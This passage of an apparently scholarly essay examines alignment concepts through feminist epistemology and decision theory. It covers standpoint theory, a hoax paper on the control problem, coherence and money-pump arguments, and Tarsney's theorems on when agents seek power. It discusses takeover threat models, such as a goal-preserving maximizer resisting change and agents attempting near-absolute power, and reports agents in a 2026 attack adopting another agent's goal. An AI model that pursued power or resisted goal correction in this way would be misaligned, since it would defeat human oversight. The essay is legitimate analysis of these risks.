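How much better a rival concept has to predict depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. Dung applies the philosopher Heather Douglas's argument from inductive risk. Researchers can err in either direction, so how much evidence they should demand depends on which error would do more harm. A laboratory that wrongly gave up the assumption that capable systems seek power might be unprepared for one that did. If it wrongly kept the assumption, it might spend years on the wrong problem. Someone who thinks the first mistake far worse can reasonably demand more from a rival concept, but should give this as the reason so that readers don't mistake a decision to be cautious for a finding.

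The concept of a moving Earth came through such questioning well. When Copernicus placed the Sun at the centre in 1543, he praised it as a ruler on a royal throne, which is not evidence about the planets. His followers explained the missing parallax by saying that the stars were enormously far away, which looked like an excuse. In 1610 Galileo saw that Venus has phases like the Moon's, which ruled out Ptolemy's system. But Tycho Brahe's system, in which the Sun circled a stationary Earth and the other planets circled the Sun, explained the phases as well as Copernicus's did.

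Later astronomers could tell the two apart. Newton's mechanics independently supported the idea that the Earth moves. In the 1720s James Bradley looked for parallax and found a different yearly shift in the stars' positions, which the Earth's motion explains. Friedrich Bessel measured a star's parallax in 1838. It was less than a ten-thousandth of a degree, so the supposed excuse had been correct. The history that vindicates the concept comes after Copernicus, when people had repeated opportunities to prove him wrong.

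In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a physician in the American South, described a mental illness he called drapetomania, which supposedly made enslaved people run away. He recommended whipping to prevent it. The diagnosis had no support outside a tradition that took slavery to be natural. A rival explanation, that people run away from slavery because they want to be free, fitted every escape Cartwright could have cited. It also predicted better, since it implied that the supposed illness would disappear when slavery did.

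Drapetomania is also a mixed claim, but that alone doesn't explain why it failed. Calling cancer a disease is a mixed claim too, because doctors generally call a condition a disease only if they judge it bad for the person and think medicine is an appropriate response. The people Cartwright diagnosed would have rejected his judgement of what was good for them, and without that judgement he had no disease to explain. A reader who knows where the diagnosis came from knows which judgement to examine and whom to ask about it. Few concepts in alignment are likely to fail as clearly as drapetomania did.

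### Objections to standpoint theory

Anyone can ask the four questions. Harding also makes the more contentious claim that people should start from marginalized lives when asking them. Other philosophers have criticized this claim on two main grounds.

One objection to standpoint theory is that it lacks evidence. Cassandra Pinnick, a philosopher of science, argues that standpoint theorists claim research is more objective when it starts from marginalized lives, but don't produce results to support this. If the claim is true, someone should be able to compare such research with other research and show the difference. Susan Haack makes a related complaint about theorists who credited women with a distinctive way of thinking, more intuitive and holistic than men's. She regards this as an old stereotype with no evidence behind it. Other critics add that praising the stereotype may help keep women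 in traditional roles.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders reply that the view Haack criticizes is obsolete, and that feminist philosophers considered it only briefly in the 1980s, when it was already controversial. Most have also given up the idea that any group's perspective is automatically better. They now claim that members of a subordinated group sometimes have an advantage on a particular problem, because they have needed accurate knowledge of the people with power over them. This narrower claim can be tested. The encyclopedia cites work by Kristina Rolin and Alison Wylie on why so few women become scientists, a topic on which researchers with a feminist standpoint produced theories that fitted the evidence better. But that is a single topic, close to the researchers' own lives, and Rolin and Wylie are sympathetic to standpoint theory. So is Elizabeth Anderson,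 who wrote the encyclopedia's entry and takes part in the debate.

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) review broader evidence from psychology and the study of organizations in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*. People in socially uniform groups tend to assume that the others know and think what they do, so they share less information and are more likely to keep doubts to themselves. Groups whose members disagree do better at the Wason selection task, a puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. AI engineers often settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote. Fazelpour and Fleisher connect this practice with systems that wrongly label posts in African American English as toxic or fail to recognize homophobic posts as hate speech.

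These findings only partly answer Pinnick. They suggest that mixed groups often reason better, which is a weaker claim than saying that one starting point is better than another. Fazelpour and Fleisher accept standpoint theory, but they point out that if people in different positions simply have different evidence, this supports a similar case for including marginalized people. A critic of alignment's concepts can rely on the weaker claim without settling the dispute over standpoints.

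The second ground is a puzzle that Louise Antony called the bias paradox. Feminist critics object to sexist bias in science, which suggests that bias is bad. They also deny that anyone is free of bias, and they recommend that feminist values inform research. If all bias is bad, their objection applies to their own research too. If bias is acceptable, they seem to have no grounds for objecting to sexist science.

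Antony's solution is to deny that bias is bad in itself. The data always fit more than one theory, so researchers without any prior leanings could not get started. A doctor who suspects common illnesses before rare ones has a bias that helps patients. Antony proposes that researchers find out empirically which biases help and which mislead. The obvious worry is that these researchers will have biases of their own.

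Longino's account offers a way around that worry, because nobody has to sort good biases from bad ones in advance. People with different biases criticize one another, and the bad biases should lose out as long as her conditions for fair criticism hold. Anderson adds a test for individual projects. Values may influence the assumptions that connect evidence to a theory, but they must not prevent researchers from discovering that the values themselves rest on a mistake. Women mathematicians who test the claim that women can't do mathematics have to assume that they are competent. They are not dogmatic if they open their calculations to public criticism, since critics could still show that they were wrong.

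Kristen Intemann combines the two traditions in what she calls feminist standpoint empiricism, and thinks that better values tend to produce better theories. She also questions whether scientists should tolerate every set of values indefinitely, and argues that they need not take theories based on racist and sexist values seriously if long inquiry has shown those values to be unjustified. That seems right for drapetomania, but it helps little with alignment, where few disputes about values have been through such an inquiry. A critic who dismissed a concept because of its founders' politics would be skipping the inquiry that Intemann requires. Anderson's test is easier to use. One can ask the critic what finding would persuade her that the concept is sound, and ask its defender what finding would persuade him that it is not.

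### The critics' own concepts

Critics of alignment have inherited concepts too, and strong reflexivity applies equally to them. Some critics, for example, would like to replace control with *care*. In moral philosophy, the ethics of care draws on values that many cultures associate with women's roles. Some early standpoint theorists also relied on a psychoanalytic story in which girls raised by women identify with their mothers and come to think in terms of relationships, while boys define themselves against their mothers and become detached.

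Many arguments that mention care do not need the story. A critic who says that alignment researchers overlook the people who label data has to show that this work exists and affects the results, and can do so without saying anything about how women think. Practice is also a simpler explanation of why carers notice things that others miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that car mechanics know better than car owners what is wrong with a car, because of what they do all day. Studying men who do the same work as female carers could test the two explanations. These men should notice the same things if practice explains what carers know, but many of them should not if upbringing explains it.

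*Marginality* needs similar treatment. Black and lesbian feminists objected that early theories of "women" described white, middle-class, heterosexual women, and a theory of "the marginalized" could repeat the mistake. A data labeler paid by the item may want strict rules that are quick to apply, while someone whose benefit claim a program rejected may want the rules to allow exceptions. Researchers who warned of AI catastrophe twenty years ago, when most computer scientists ignored them, could also have called themselves marginal.

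The encyclopedia lists what a standpoint theorist must specify, including whose position has the advantage, on which subjects, compared with whom, and why. These details make the claim narrow enough for others to check. For example, a data labeler probably knows better than a laboratory's managers which rating instructions are impossible to follow. Her job gives her no advantage in judging whether a theorem about rational choice is valid, although she may well notice that the theorem's assumptions don't describe anyone she knows.

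### Who should take part

Recruiting people by demographic group is not enough, since nobody is born with a standpoint. Fazelpour and Fleisher add that achieving one requires reflecting with members of the group and resisting the oppression it faces. They also argue, contrary to the common view, that disagreement matters for more than subjective tasks. For instance, medical specialists disagree about how to label clinical data, and their disagreements can be informative. A mixed group is most useful when a task is complex, is uncertain or requires local knowledge, and it makes little difference to routine work.

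Mixed groups also have drawbacks. People from different disciplines misunderstand one another, discussion takes longer, and junior members may stay silent unless the institution treats them as equals. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest that participants exchange their reasons as well as their verdicts. They also want developers to keep a record of disagreements, because dissent among well-informed people is a reason to be less confident.

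Dung wants alignment researchers, other disciplines such as ethics, and citizens' panels to scrutinize value judgements in particular. A citizens' panel is a large, representative group that hears from experts and then deliberates. He would not give the public the last word, because researchers may have relevant expertise and a liberal society leaves people some room to act on their own convictions. A panel seems well suited to deciding whose idea of helpfulness a developer should train for, but experiments are a better way to find out whether trained systems behave like utility maximizers.

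The group should also include people who defend the concept. If every member already thinks the concept is outdated, the group is as uniform in its views as the community it criticizes.

### A hoax about superintelligence

*Super-Frankenstein and the Masculine Imaginary*, a manuscript on feminist epistemology and AI safety, was a hoax. Boghossian, Lindsay and Pluckrose wrote it under the name of an invented scholar, Stephanie Moore, and submitted it to the journal *Feminist Theory* in 2018 as one of a series of fake papers. They wanted to show that journals would publish dense and incoherent theory if it treated whiteness, maleness, science and reason as oppressive.

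The manuscript claims that white men fear superintelligent machines because they foresee being dominated as they have dominated others. It then treats the control problem, which is how to keep a superintelligent system beneficial to people, as another expression of the urge to dominate. This is a clear case of the genetic fallacy. People with no wish to dominate anyone could still want a machine to stop when they tell it to, and the manuscript gives no reason to think they would be wrong.

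Boghossian and colleagues published a letter dated 17 July 2018 in which an assistant at the journal wrote that the reviewers found the manuscript "a strong piece", suggested minor revisions and invited a new version. The only comment they reproduce asked for a shorter text that met the journal's requirements. They list the paper as awaiting a decision after the first round, and the journal never published it.

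If the hoaxers' account is complete, the reviewers let some extraordinary assertions pass, including the claim that white men are building AI because they are losing confidence in their ability to control women and other marginalized groups. A reader who knew the four questions would have asked for evidence. But the account is the hoaxers' own and covers only one round of review. Critics replied that the hoaxers had not sent comparable nonsense to journals in other fields, so the project had no control group and could not show that these journals were worse than others. They also pointed out that reviewers ordinarily assume an author is honest, and that journals had rejected several of the other fake papers.

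The manuscript is also less absurd than its authors' summary of it. They say it recommends giving AI control over humanity, but its conclusion is that researchers should give empathy and emotion a place beside empirical work. It cites a real finding, that machine-learning systems pick up stereotypes from ordinary text. It also raises the fair question of who could still object under a proposal to have a benevolent machine govern the world. A reviewer who agreed with these points might have read the rest too generously, and reviewers of sincere papers can make the same mistake.

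### Checks a reviewer can use

Among the existing tools for reviewing alignment research, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes eight principles and scores a paper on each as 0 (absent), 1 (partial) or 2 (met). A reader who hesitates between two scores must give the lower one unless the paper shows explicit evidence for the higher. In a trial on eight alignment papers, raters agreed with a kappa of 0.79, higher than any of the values listed earlier for Smart and colleagues' study. Eight papers is a very small sample, but the difference is plausible because readers can more easily agree on whether a paper releases its code than on what it assumes about human nature.

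Navaie also coded ten papers by himself as a pilot for a larger study. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks, but none of the ten cited an independent check of its central claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as 28%. The measure is also rather harsh, since other researchers have seldom replicated a paper's claim before it is published. Navaie acknowledges that a single coder cannot establish reliability, and the full study will have two.

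His principles concern experiments and safety claims, but a reviewer can adapt several of them to a paper that criticizes a concept:

- A second coder from outside the author's camp reads the same texts with the same questions, and the author reports how often the two agreed.
- A researcher who uses the concept writes a reply, which the journal prints with the paper. If the defender does not recognize the view under attack, the author has to revise the description before criticizing it.
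- The author labels conjectures and value judgements as such.
- The author puts the four questions to the proposed replacement as well.
- The author names at least one prediction that would come out differently if the revised concept were correct, and records it before seeing the results.

The last check is the most demanding, but even the hoax manuscript could have met it. The manuscript includes the claim that a superintelligence whose makers try to control it will learn to dominate others in turn. A reviewer could have asked what this implies for existing systems. One implication is that models trained under tight restrictions should try to control other agents more often than similar models trained under loose ones. An experimenter could compare the two, and the author would have to say in advance which result would count against the claim.

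## The rational utility-maximizing agent

Alignment researchers inherited the expected utility maximizer from economists, who had taken it from game theory. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They wanted to analyse players who choose some of their moves at random, as poker players do when they bluff. To compare such strategies, they had to average a player's payoffs, which makes sense only if the numbers measure how much the player wants each outcome. They showed that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences satisfy a few conditions, and added the full proof in 1947.

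### The four axioms

The conditions apply to *lotteries*, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. In the table, X ≽ Y means the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y means it likes X more than Y. The symbols follow a modern version of the conditions in the philosopher Elliott Thornley's essay *There are no coherence theorems* (2023).

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
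| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries. | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X |
| Transitivity | Its rankings carry over from one pair to the next. | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change their order. | If X ≻ Y and 0 < p < 1, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z |
| Continuity | If Y lies between X and Z, one mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then for some p and q between 0 and 1, pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z |

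If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a number u(ω) for every outcome ω such that

L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(ω) × u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω) × u(ω),

where L(ω) is the probability of ω in lottery L. The agent then chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility. If it violates even one axiom, no such numbers exist. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, adds that the numbers have no natural zero or unit. Anyone may replace u with au + b for a positive a, much as one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.

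People don't always satisfy the axioms. The economist Maurice Allais pointed out that many would take a certain $1 million over a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second implies the reverse. No utility function fits both choices, so together they violate the independence axiom. Researchers still disagree about whether the people or the axiom is mistaken.

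### From war planning to AI

The theory attracted eager interest at the RAND Corporation, a think tank in California that advised the US military. Around 1952 Merrill Flood, a mathematician there, had his three teenage children bid for a babysitting job, which would go to whoever asked for the least money. He allowed them to form a coalition and share the gains, but after a week they had not agreed on one, and the winning bid was ninety cents. Flood calculated that this was grossly irrational and compared it with warring nations' failure to split the difference.

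*How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (Erickson, Klein, Daston and colleagues, 2013) is a history of "Cold War rationality". Its proponents hoped to find one account of rational choice that would apply to families, firms, computers and nuclear powers. According to the book, they seldom questioned the assumption that rationality consists of rules, preferably ones a machine could follow without judgement. Earlier thinkers had often contrasted reason with mechanical rule-following.

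The political theorist S. M. Amadae (2016) argues in *Prisoners of Reason* that treating game theory as a complete account of coherent action makes escalation dominance look logically superior to mutual deterrence. Escalation dominance is the ability to prevail at every level of a conflict, an advantage that, in her view, no superpower can keep over another. A game theorist could answer that which strategy looks superior depends on the payoffs an analyst enters. Thomas Schelling, for example, doubted that games in which one side's gain is the other's loss were a good model of strategy.

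Other insiders questioned assumptions besides those about payoffs. Morgenstern wondered whether cooperation might be more natural than conflict. Herbert Simon, who helped found both artificial intelligence and cognitive science, thought that people search with rules of thumb and don't find the best option. AI researchers therefore had an alternative to the utility-maximizing agent from the start.

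By the 1970s and 1980s, as Weintraub (2016) recounts in *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality*, many researchers had concluded that people fall far short of the standard. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky catalogued these shortcomings. Military funding for the human sciences dried up, and researchers who had argued with one another withdrew into separate specialties.

The maximizer became a standard for machines instead. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published what became the leading AI textbook, which organizes the subject around rational agents and teaches the axioms of utility. In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that self-improving machines would come to satisfy the axioms, because violating them would create vulnerabilities through which the machines would lose resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, popularized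 the argument in essays such as *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*.

The theorem hardly changed, but its use did. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used it to assign payoffs to players, RAND's analysts used it to give advice, and Russell and Norvig used it to set a goal for designers. Omohundro used it to predict what machines will become. A prediction needs evidence that a definition or a piece of advice does not, and the evidence he offered was that other kinds of agent lose money.

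### How a money pump works

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each time strongly enough to pay $1 for the better item. It starts with A. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and $1, and it accepts. It then pays $1 to swap C for B, and another $1 to swap B for A. The agent now has A again and is $3 poorer. It wanted each trade, but after 100 cycles it will have lost $300.

People can also lose money because they don't know what is coming, which doesn't show that their preferences are irrational. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) therefore considers agents who know all the decisions they will face and still end up paying for something they could have kept for free. He constructs money pumps against violations of each of the four axioms. His book is the most thorough defence of the idea that rational agents maximize expected utility.

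Alignment researchers have often described the argument as a set of "coherence theorems", according to which any agent that does not maximize expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards. Thornley objects that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about such strategies, and the complete class theorem, which researchers also cite, is about them but applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

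One critic replied in the comments below Thornley's essay with a short theorem about an agent that names a price for moving from any possible world to any other. If nobody can pump money from the agent, its preferences among any three worlds do not form a cycle. The critic pointed out that this set-up implicitly assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every pair of worlds, but thought it unfair to accuse writers of error for leaving an assumption out of an English summary. Still, Thornley and the critic agreed that the case for AI risk cannot rest on coherence alone and must also explain why a system would have goals in the first place.

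### Agents that cannot rank everything

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) treats completeness as necessary for an agent to choose at all, because one that could not compare two actions might have no way to decide between them. But *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms.

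Thornley distinguishes indifference from a *preferential gap*, in which an agent neither prefers one option nor finds the two exactly equal. We can tell them apart by slightly improving one option. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer one if a dollar is added to it. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none if the egg comes with an extra dollar. This person can pick one at random, so having to act doesn't force anyone to have complete preferences.

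A trader can try to exploit the gap. Suppose the agent owns the egg and the trader offers to swap it for the album. The agent has no preference, so it may accept. The trader then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and $1. The agent also has no preference between keeping the album and getting the egg back for a dollar, so it may accept again and end up with the egg it started with and $1 less.

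The agent can avoid this loss by following a rule never to choose anything it likes strictly less than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg for free, the agent refuses to buy it back and keeps the album. It has no preference against keeping the album, so the rule doesn't require it to act against its wishes.

Thornley proves that the rule protects an agent from every money pump of this kind and never requires it to act against a preference. His proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Sami Petersen has worked out a similar rule in more formal detail. An agent that follows either rule violates completeness, so it can't be an expected utility maximizer, but the trader still gains nothing from it.

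Incomplete preferences have other drawbacks, though. Suppose someone cannot rank three apples, or three oranges, against one apple and one orange. If she values gambles by their expected contents, she will prefer a coin flip between three apples and three oranges to one of each for certain, since the coin flip gives her 1.5 of each on average. But she doesn't prefer either prize to the certain option. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves that such conflicts are general. If preferences over a rich enough set of options are incomplete, one must give up either independence or the principle that a better gamble must include some better prize.

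Thornley's rule shows that a capable agent could have gaps, but trained systems may not have them. Levine gives a more cautious argument for maximization. Competition may eliminate agents with exploitable inconsistencies, and developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning, which scores actions with a single numerical reward. Such training may well remove gaps. But, as Levine notes, a system that earned rewards in training doesn't always pursue reward afterwards.

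Even if every axiom held, maximizing utility would take a great deal of computation. A plan with 30 yes-or-no decisions has over a billion versions, and a real task involves many more decisions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) cites the philosopher Adam Bales's argument that behaving like a maximizer can take a lot of resources and bring only limited benefits. A system might do better to accept an occasional inconsistency than to spend time searching for all of them.

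The other problem is that the concept can become empty. Any sequence of actions maximizes expected utility if it is assigned a utility of 1 and every alternative is assigned 0. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, this is true even of an "agent" that does nothing. Anyone making a prediction about AI therefore has to specify which outcomes the system's utility depends on, because the axioms don't.

### What economists added

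Feminist critics had already examined the assumptions economists add to the axioms. In *Feminist Critiques of the Separative Model of Self*, the sociologist Paula England and Barbara Kilbourne (1990) identified four in mainstream economics: people are selfish, nobody can compare one person's utility with another's, tastes come from outside the economy and don't change, and individuals are rational. England argued that the first three come from seeing people as *separative selves*, her term for people whose tastes are unaffected by others and who do not empathize with others' gains and losses.

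In *The Separative Self*, England also finds a male-centred bias in what economists assume about families. Economists have usually modelled people as selfish in markets and generous at home. If they assume that a husband takes his wife's interests to heart, they have little reason to ask whether he uses his earnings to get his way. The economist Julie Nelson objected that her profession had defined itself as the study of choice by detached individuals, and so neglected dependence and care. She proposed that economists study how people get what they need to live.

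Defenders of utility theory reply that none of this is in the axioms. A parent with one dose of medicine may assign a utility of 10 to her child's recovery and 1 to her own. She maximizes expected utility by giving the dose to her child. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) makes the general point that expected utility maximization is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes.

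The reply is correct about selfishness. The theorem doesn't provide a way to compare people's welfare, because the unit of each person's utility scale is arbitrary. Multiplying all of Ann's utilities by 100 wouldn't change any of her choices, so we can't tell from her choices alone whether she gains more than Ben from a meal. But this doesn't show that comparison is impossible, and the economist John Harsanyi accepted the axioms and still compared people's welfare.

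The feminist critique therefore applies to what economists habitually add, and alignment researchers have additions of their own:

| Subject | What the axioms require | What economists often add | What AI threat models often add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of goals | Nothing | Self-interest | Goals that conflict with human welfare |
| Change over time | Nothing; they describe preferences at one time | Fixed tastes | Stable goals that the system protects |
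| Other people | Nothing | Tastes immune to their influence | People as obstacles or resources |
| Comparing welfare | Nothing | Comparison is impossible | Usually nothing |
| Appetite for resources | Nothing | More is better | Unlimited or very large appetite |
| Thoroughness | Consistency over all lotteries | The best affordable choice | A search that includes ways to gain power |

There are separate arguments for some of these additions. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, because the change would probably result in fewer paperclips. But this argument only works if the goal is already fixed and concerns the distant future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar picture in moral philosophy, where the ideal self is a "sturdy fortress" whose long-range plans survive all interference. Feminists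 object that real selves are more open to influence. AI agents can be open to influence too, and Levine notes that in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, hundreds of agents took up a goal that another agent had given them. This isn't reassuring about safety, but it doesn't fit the picture of an agent whose goals nobody else affects.

### When power is useful

Instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect an agent to seek many resources whatever its goal, and Tarsney has tested how far this reasoning holds. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, although he is sceptical of the coherence arguments for that assumption. He models the agent as moving through a tree of choices and chance events, and defines its power at any point as the range of lotteries over final outcomes that it could still bring about.

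He draws the agent's utility function at random to represent ignorance of its goals. He assumes only that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no range of utility functions is ruled out, and that the agent almost certainly cares about something. He then asks which of two positions such an agent is more likely to choose.

If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, the agent is more likely to choose it. This isn't certain, because the additional lotteries may be of no use to the agent. But if the larger range extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses the position with the larger range with probability 1. Survival usually counts as an increase in power in this sense, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could normally get about the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information never reduces an agent's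 options, since the agent can ignore it.

Real choices usually close some possibilities while opening others, and Tarsney proves a negative result about such choices. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 0 for one outcome and 1 for all the others, has an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 11/12 in the second. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for all the others, has an expected utility of 1/9 in the first position and 3/12 in the second. The first agent therefore prefers the first position and the second agent prefers the second, so no ranking of the two positions by power predicts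 both choices.

Tarsney shows that the problem is general. Without further information about where an agent's goals came from, no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one the agent is more likely to choose. The claim that power is useful for most goals is therefore partly right, but it often can't be used to predict what an agent will choose.

The result predicts more when an agent has a chance of near-absolute power, meaning that it could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Almost every expected utility maximizer would find that attractive. How much risk it would take depends on its alternatives. Suppose that near-absolute power is worth 0.9 to an agent, its present position 0.6, and a failed attempt 0. It will make the attempt if the chance of failure is below one third, because 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. If its present position is worth 0.85, it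 will do so only if the chance of failure is below about 6%. The result predicts much less in a world with many strong rivals, where attempts at power are risky and no one can expect near-complete control.

Under Tarsney's definition, an agent can also have power without taking it from others. In his example, friends ordering pizza are all so deferential that each could get any topping by asking, so each has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other. Threat models that treat people as obstacles depend on this further assumption, which resembles the separative self.

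Developers don't choose goals at random, and Tarsney doesn't claim they do. Training might produce a strong aversion to power-seeking, or a goal that an agent can satisfy with modest resources. But he points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should worry people. The agent in his model also compares every strategy in its tree, so the theorems don't cover a system like Carlsmith's electricity planner, which never considers taking power.

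### Whether language models have utilities

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether the preferences that language models express fit a utility function. They used 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes and repeatedly asked models which of two they would prefer, varying the order of the options. They fitted the answers with a model that gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

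P(model chooses x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time.

The answers of larger models fitted this pattern better than those of smaller ones. If every answer were a coin flip, preferences among three outcomes would form a cycle 25% of the time, but in the largest models they did so less than 1% of the time. The larger models also tended to value a lottery at about the average utility of its prizes. In open-ended questions, they chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, Mazeika and colleagues inferred that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

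These results are evidence that a language model's stated preferences are not just noise. They are weaker evidence for the coherence argument, because training could explain them. Models learn from text by people who mostly agree that health is better than illness, and developers then often train them to score well on a single measure of what raters like. Larger models are better at imitating a consistent speaker. This explanation does not require that anyone exploited the inconsistent models or that capable systems avoid losses in general.

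A utility function that comes from training is no less dangerous than any other if the system acts on it outside the questionnaire. But if training is the cause, different training should produce different preferences, and possibly less coherent ones. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new questions. One could separate the explanations by comparing models of equal ability whose training rewarded consistency to different degrees.

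The method also has difficulty detecting preferential gaps, because a model that must choose one of two outcomes can't answer that it has no preference. If it always chooses whichever option comes first, the average over both orders is 50%, which looks like indifference. The method can still detect cyclic preferences, so the study tested one consequence of transitivity fairly well, but it largely assumed completeness.

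### Systematic and random errors

A maximizer with the wrong goal should make systematic errors, missing its developers' target in the same direction every time. Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether the failures of current models look like this. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into *bias*, the part that stays the same, and *variance*, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. They defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

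incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

For example, suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, but its answers average 100, so its incoherence is 1.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two of OpenAI's reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on difficult science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models were usually more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones their incoherence stayed about the same or rose. They also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer step by step, and found that larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance. They concluded that failures of future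 AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

However, this measure of incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 80 to 10 and variance from 20 to 10, incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.5, although total error drops from 100 to 20. A system could also have one stable goal and still vary in how it pursues that goal, just as a chess player who always wants to win makes different mistakes in different games. And a wrong answer to a science question is an error of knowledge, so it reveals little about the system's goals.

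Newer systems also work reliably for much longer. Levine reports that by May 2026 the best could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about sixteen hours, with a success rate of about 50%. If such a task had 160 steps and any mistake caused failure, that success rate would require an error rate of about 0.4% per step. These systems therefore either seldom make random errors or notice and correct them. Either way, they are more like agents that pursue a goal effectively than the earlier results suggest.

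The two studies don't contradict each other, because they measured different things. One model could give consistent answers to short questions about what is desirable, as Mazeika and colleagues found, and still perform inconsistently on long tasks, as Hägele and colleagues found. In *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Qian, Storkey and He (2026) measure how much value an agent loses by not taking the best action. They found in two simple simulated environments that agents lost more when conditions after training differed from those during it, and less when developers had varied the training conditions. How closely a system resembles a maximizer therefore depends on the conditions in which one tests it.

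### A narrower concept

Alignment researchers can keep much of what is useful in the maximizer without assuming all of it. Let O be a list of outcomes, D a set of situations over a stated period, and K(d) the options that a system actually considers in situation d. The system *pursues goals within limits* if it has transitive strict preferences over lotteries on O, stable throughout D, such that in every situation d in D,

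P(it chooses an option to which it strictly prefers nothing else in K(d)) ≥ 1 − ε.

The preferences may leave some pairs unranked, and ε is the rate at which the system departs from its preferences. The researcher has to fix O before observing the behaviour, since otherwise any behaviour would fit. The share of unranked pairs also matters, because a system with no preferences would pass the test trivially. An expected utility maximizer is the special case in which every pair is ranked, the other axioms hold, K(d) contains every available option, D includes all situations, and ε is 0.

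An agent that pays a company's invoices may, over an eight-hour session, rank paid invoices above unpaid ones, choose accordingly 95% of the time, and consider only commands in the accounting software. Someone who predicts that this agent will take over other computers has to explain why it would start to consider that option and why it would prefer it. More capable agents may well consider more options, so K(d) should be measured again with each new model.

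The revised concept also changes what an experimenter can find. She could collect pairs of outcomes in which a model chooses each outcome about equally often. Some pairs would contain outcomes of the same kind, such as two sums of money, and others would contain outcomes of very different kinds. She would then add the same small benefit to one outcome in each pair. If the model is close to a maximizer, the benefit should shift its choices in both groups, after allowing for noise in its answers. If the benefit shifts only the choices between outcomes of the same kind, the model probably has preferential gaps. Before running the test, she and a defender of the maximizer concept would have to agree on how large a shift counts.

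## General intelligence

Psychologists developed the modern concept of general intelligence to compare people. AI researchers have since applied it to machines, either quoting psychologists or adapting their tests. The concept combines the observation that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others with the stronger idea that each mind has some amount of a single ability. A threat model that places a future machine far above people on one scale depends on the stronger idea or something close to it.

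### From Galton to the IQ test

*The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) traces the use of mental ability as a basis for political power back to Aristotle, who held that people with reason should rule and those without it were slaves by nature. European writers returned to this argument to justify colonial conquest. Some scientists then tried to rank races, classes and sexes by measuring skulls, but by the middle of the nineteenth century their own data had discredited the method.

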